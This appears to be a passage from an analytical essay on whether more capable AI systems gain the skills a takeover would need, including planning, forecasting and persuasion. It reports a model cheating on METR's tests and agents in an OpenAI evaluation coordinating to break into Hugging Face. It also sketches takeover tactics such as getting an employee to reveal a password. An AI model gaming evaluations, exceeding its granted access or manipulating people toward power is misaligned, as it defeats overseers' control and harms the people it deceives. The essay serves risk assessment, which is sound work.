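Paid freelance work is messy in this way. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects from 23 fields, averaging at least 25 hours of professional work each. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had a success rate of about 16%, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 4.17% for Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. This pattern fits the bridge premise, but the Center for AI Safety also gave the newest models better supporting software, which will account for some of the gain.

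These results put a model far below the ordinary professional on most long projects. It could still do harm, because an agent that fails at five projects in six can try all six and succeed at one. Failed attempts have few consequences in freelance work, but in a takeover attempt one failure might be enough to alert people, as with the failed steps in the last section.

### Forecasting

Any long plan depends on predicting what other people will do, so a useful test is Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. When they published it, professionals were still well ahead of AI.

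The forecasting platform Metaculus has since run regular contests between bots and professional forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots, most of them built by outsiders, competed on 297 questions, and the professionals stayed ahead by a small margin. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) reports a statistical tie in the following round, where a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points.

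AI systems have also beaten the public, taking first and second place in September 2026 in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to anyone (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the best of Metaculus's own bots had come 37th of 551 in summer 2025, 23rd of 539 that autumn and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. Those bots were simple programs, and specialist teams may build better ones, so better models may not be the only reason for the jump to first place.

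The prediction has held so far, since a tie with professionals isn't outperformance and most people who enter an open contest have no training. But the 20-point lead disappeared within about a year, and anyone who still expects AI to stop at the professional level needs a reason. Narayanan and Kapoor's reason is that some uncertainty is unavoidable. That limits how well anyone can perform, but it doesn't imply that today's professionals have already reached the limit.

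Another comparison, ForecastBench, gives a similar result but has a serious weakness. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The institute last collected their predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Many questions come with a market price. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. An entrant could therefore do well by copying the price, which a system could not do when planning something that no market covers.

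Forecasting provides unusually good evidence that stronger models are themselves better at a skill used in planning. Metaculus runs simple bots that make one internet search, forecast five times with the same prompt and combine the answers. In the second quarter of 2025, the best of these bots came second in Metaculus' results, and those with the newest models had ranked in the top six for four quarters in a row. The program around the model was basic, so most of the bots' success must have come from the model. Metaculus' *FutureEval* later estimated that a good program improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in models, but no prompt could make a weaker model forecast as well as the best one.

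### Access that nobody gave them

Trials of shops and freelance work measure what agents gain when they mostly follow the rules, but some agents have gained things by breaking them. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts, so METR couldn't determine it precisely. The cheating itself is relevant to the bridge premise because finding an unguarded route to a reward is a skill, and a capable model used it against the testers.

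A far more serious case followed in July 2026, when agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluators would score them.

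This incident is the best evidence so far that AI systems can coordinate to gain access to real computers without the owner's consent. It is stronger evidence than a good result in a simulated shop. But a single incident can't establish that systems with higher general scores gain more access, and the agents were being tested on a skill close to breaking into computers. They also didn't have to keep what they had gained for months while people tried to remove them, as a takeover would require.

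### One general ability or shared training?

Newer models score higher on the ECI, finish longer tasks, complete more freelance projects and forecast better. The bridge premise predicts this correlation, but it would also appear if no general ability existed.

A company that builds a new model usually increases computing power, improves the data, and trains the model on code, mathematics, office work and computer use, all at once. Suppose training in programming adds 10 points a year to one skill and separate training in bargaining adds 10 points a year to another. Across several years of models, the two skills would correlate perfectly and a single index would summarise both very well, even if learning to program did not improve bargaining.

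The explanations lead to different expectations about takeover. If one general ability raises all the scores, a model should also get better at things nobody trained it to do, such as avoiding its overseers. If shared training raises them, a model should improve mainly at the skills companies work on. The second explanation is only partly reassuring, because companies are working hard on long tasks, business and computer security.

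Several facts favour shared training as the explanation. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led the ECI overall and set a record of 170 on its mathematics version, but scored 164 on the software version, behind Fable 5.1's 167. *How to game the METR plot* describes how training on cybersecurity contests could raise a model's time horizon, because so many of METR's tasks of a few hours come from such contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six tasks of two to four hours, and the paper suggests this was because most were security contests and AI companies were wary of teaching such skills in early 2025.

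The strongest evidence is the difference in how models perform on tasks that a computer can check and tasks that need judgment. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well in coding and mathematics because a program can verify the answer. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes years to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. If one general ability determined performance on every task, models that finish week-long programming tasks should not have this much trouble grading an argument a few pages long.

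In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. They still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. They think how soon AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do.

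AI systems are also improving at open-ended work. METR's staff rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Small gains in general scores may also have large practical effects. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, discusses METR's estimate that AI may have doubled the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, and concludes that a moderate rise in ECI brought a big rise in useful research labour. He infers this from one company's recent history, and he allows that progress may also have become easier for other reasons. His conclusion is still relevant because research is open-ended work, and AI research is one of the abilities on Bostrom's list that could lead to the others.

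Some evidence also suggests that skills carry over from one area to another. In the *PRECOCIAL* experiments, programs chosen for planning puzzles also prepared networks for text. Shared training can't explain that result, because the experiments deliberately varied the training. The business trials don't isolate the effect of training in this way, because they compare finished products whose makers changed everything at once. A similar experiment on acquiring resources would train copies of one model on different subjects, such as mathematics and bargaining, and then have each copy run the same shop.

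Based on the record, I think both explanations are partly true, and shared training explains more than enthusiasts for a single scale assume.

A takeover would require skill at both checkable and open-ended tasks. A program can verify whether an agent got into a computer or how much money a simulated shop made, so companies can train these skills through millions of attempts. They can't yet train a model this way to gain lasting control over people who resist, because simulations of governments and armies aren't realistic enough. Until they are, a model's skill at this would have to carry over from other tasks, and the results on open-ended work suggest that such carry-over is still limited.

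## Are more capable AI systems more persuasive?

Persuasion is a good test of whether AI's progress on checkable tasks carries over to open-ended ones. Researchers can ask people their opinions before and after a conversation, so there is far more data on persuasion than on most of the skills a takeover would need. Persuasion is also the hardest case for a measure that favours simple environments, because a persuader's environment consists of other people. Universal intelligence gives any particular set of people almost no weight, and people don't react to an action in a fixed way.

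*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or in the evening. Some believed they were chatting with an AI and others with a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many assumed that an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it. The model's persuasiveness therefore depended partly on what people believed about it, not only on its skill.

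### Size, training and prompts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Each model tried to move people towards an assigned position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025, one of the most persuasive models, shifted opinion by almost 12 points. Talking with GPT-4o changed people's minds 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

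The experiments also separated several possible sources of persuasiveness.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in initial training, all models | 1.59 |
| The same, with later training held constant | 1.83 |
| Choosing the most promising of several replies, open models | 2.32 |
| The same method, models with their developers' own later training | 0.63 |
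| Imitating earlier successful conversations, open models | 0.26 (may be chance) |
| Asking for facts and evidence instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change opinion most. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

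Developers' own training can affect persuasiveness more than model size does. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, but the newer one shifted opinion by 3.5 points more in a direct comparison. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, getting the same gain from size alone would take about 160 times as much computing power.

Subtler strategies did not help much. Moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's own values, worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. These results give little support to the idea that an AI would persuade people by understanding each of them well.

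The results give the bridge premise mixed support. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same later training, none of it aimed at persuasion, the larger models still persuaded people better. Differences in later training can't explain that result, so some persuasive skill does seem to come with general improvement. But among models with their developers' own training, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. If size is a fair proxy for general ability, a high general score is a weak predictor of which of these models will persuade best. Size is an imperfect proxy, though, because later training can also raise general scores.

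Persuasiveness that comes from targeted training weakens the bridge premise, but it doesn't make takeover less likely, because a developer could add this skill to a system that already plans well. Sam Altman expects superhuman persuasion to arrive before superhuman general intelligence, which fits this pattern better than the idea that all abilities rise together.

### AI against human persuaders

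Earlier language models were about as persuasive as ordinary people. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, messages written by a model typically moved opinion by 2 to 4 points, roughly as much as messages by members of the public. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven studies from 2023 to 2025 and found AI and people about equally persuasive on average, according to Tadepalli (2026) in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. The meta-analysis also found that results varied widely between studies, largely because of differences in context.

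AI did better in live conversation. Francesco Salvi and colleagues found in 2025 that language models were more likely than human opponents to increase agreement. For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues recruited 1,242 people for a quiz in which players earned money for correct answers. A persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. To encourage the human persuaders to try hard, the researchers paid them when players chose the answer they had argued for.

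Players followed Claude 68% of the time and the human persuaders 60% of the time. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, players followed Claude 46% of the time and the humans 35%. Claude's influence faded as the quiz went on, but the human persuaders' influence didn't. Liu and colleagues attribute this to players discovering that the AI was unreliable.

The human persuaders in the quiz had an incentive but no special training. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with far stronger persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The study used models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken. The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points, compared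 with 8.3 for the debaters, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for random members of the public. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

Coaching did not close the gap between the debaters and the AI. Forty-three of the debaters had two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made more factual claims but were not significantly more persuasive. In the first two studies, no individual persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

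The AI exactly tied with the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

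So per message, the AI was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and it outperformed them by sending more messages. Universal intelligence doesn't measure this advantage, because Legg and Hutter's formula counts turns rather than time. An agent that answers instantly scores the same as one that gives the same answers after an hour. This is another reason not to treat persuasion as a by-product of a high score.

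Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 prediction was narrower than most of these tests. It covered only attempts to get people to act against their own interests, and it compared AI with trained humans who could work in teams and use simple tools. Changing your mind about a policy isn't against your interests. In the quiz, following bad advice did cost players money, but the human persuaders weren't trained. The 2026 experiments used trained persuaders, but they worked alone and couldn't paste in prepared text. These limits may have mattered, because the AI's lead came from writing more.

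*AI is not normal technology* nevertheless lists the prediction among those already falsified or soon to be. Taken literally, the prediction has not yet been settled. Anyone who took it to mean that AI would become no more persuasive than skilled professionals should now expect AI to surpass them, at least in written conversation.

### From opinions to actions

An AI system that wanted power would need people to do things for it, such as sending money, opening an account or following an order. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations can change behaviour as well as opinions. AI models asked 14,779 UK adults to support real causes, such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign a petition, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to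 receive updates. In two studies, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

The models and methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The two effects were almost uncorrelated in the first study and weakly correlated in the second. Supplying facts about the issue worked best for changing opinions but worst for gaining signatures, while combining several strategies produced the most signatures. The effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause. This would seriously limit an AI attempting a takeover, because a guard or administrator who understood what it wanted would probably not be sympathetic. The models had less success in persuading people to do tedious work. When participants could raise money by clicking up to 100 times, persuasion added only 2.3 clicks.

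In the fourth experiment with expert persuaders, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because trained people competed with an AI to persuade others to give up money. But many people are glad to give a few pence to a children's charity, so the result is weak evidence of how they would respond to a request that harmed them.

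Most of the change in opinion also fades:

- In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect was left after a month.
- In the comparison with experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The effect of the human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.
- When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

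How much this matters depends on what the persuader wants. Someone who reveals a password may regret it the next day but can't take it back, so a single lapse could be enough to give an AI system access. Keeping soldiers or officials obedient for years would require lasting or constantly renewed influence. None of these experiments asked anyone to reveal a password, break a rule at work or obey an order, so there is much less evidence on access and obedience than on opinions.

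### Influence campaigns outside the laboratory

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign that had used ChatGPT. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that OpenAI rated their impact 5 and 4 on a six-point scale, on which few campaigns score above 1 or 2.

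The Russian operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They ran a fake research centre whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. They also spread a fake recording in which an employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government had to deny. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators also claimed to have posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. A local news outlet confirmed one such event.

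In the Peruvian case, people did what the operators wanted, which goes further than changing a survey answer. But the schools seem to have complied more because the request appeared to come from an authority than because it was skillfully argued. Humans also did most of the work. NPR reports that the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, that AI-generated fakes were a minority of the workload, and that the operators took credit for some events they hadn't caused. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some steps made easier.

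AI contributed more to the Iranian campaign. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitches, and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled to write so convincingly a few years ago. But the social media comments the operators generated in batches attracted few likes or replies. Another Russian campaign, which OpenAI described in August, also seems to have reached relatively few people, even though it had its own website and an index that flattered Russia.

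Tadepalli argues that if AI's advantage in experiments carried over to the world, its effects should be visible by now, because every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the same models. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world*, reaches a similar conclusion but warns that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or computer security. The lack of visible effects is only moderate evidence that the advantage doesn't carry over, because OpenAI can report only the campaigns it detects, and the most successful covert campaign might go unnoticed.

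People's limited attention would explain much of the gap. If a conversation moves someone by 13 points but only one person in 100 agrees to have it, the average shift among everyone approached is 0.13 points. A leaflet that moves every recipient by 0.2 points would have a larger effect. The experiments paid their participants, who typically talked for 14 minutes in the comparison with experts. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that an AI may be unable to reach its intended audience because platforms check who their users are.

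An AI system can get people's attention more easily if it already works with the people it needs to persuade. Employees read an agent's messages as part of their job, and the agent may need to convince only one of them. Repeated contact also gives people time to notice deception, as the quiz players did, but Claude had to argue for wrong answers on about half the quiz questions. An AI system that was honest almost all the time might keep people's trust much longer, which the quiz didn't test.
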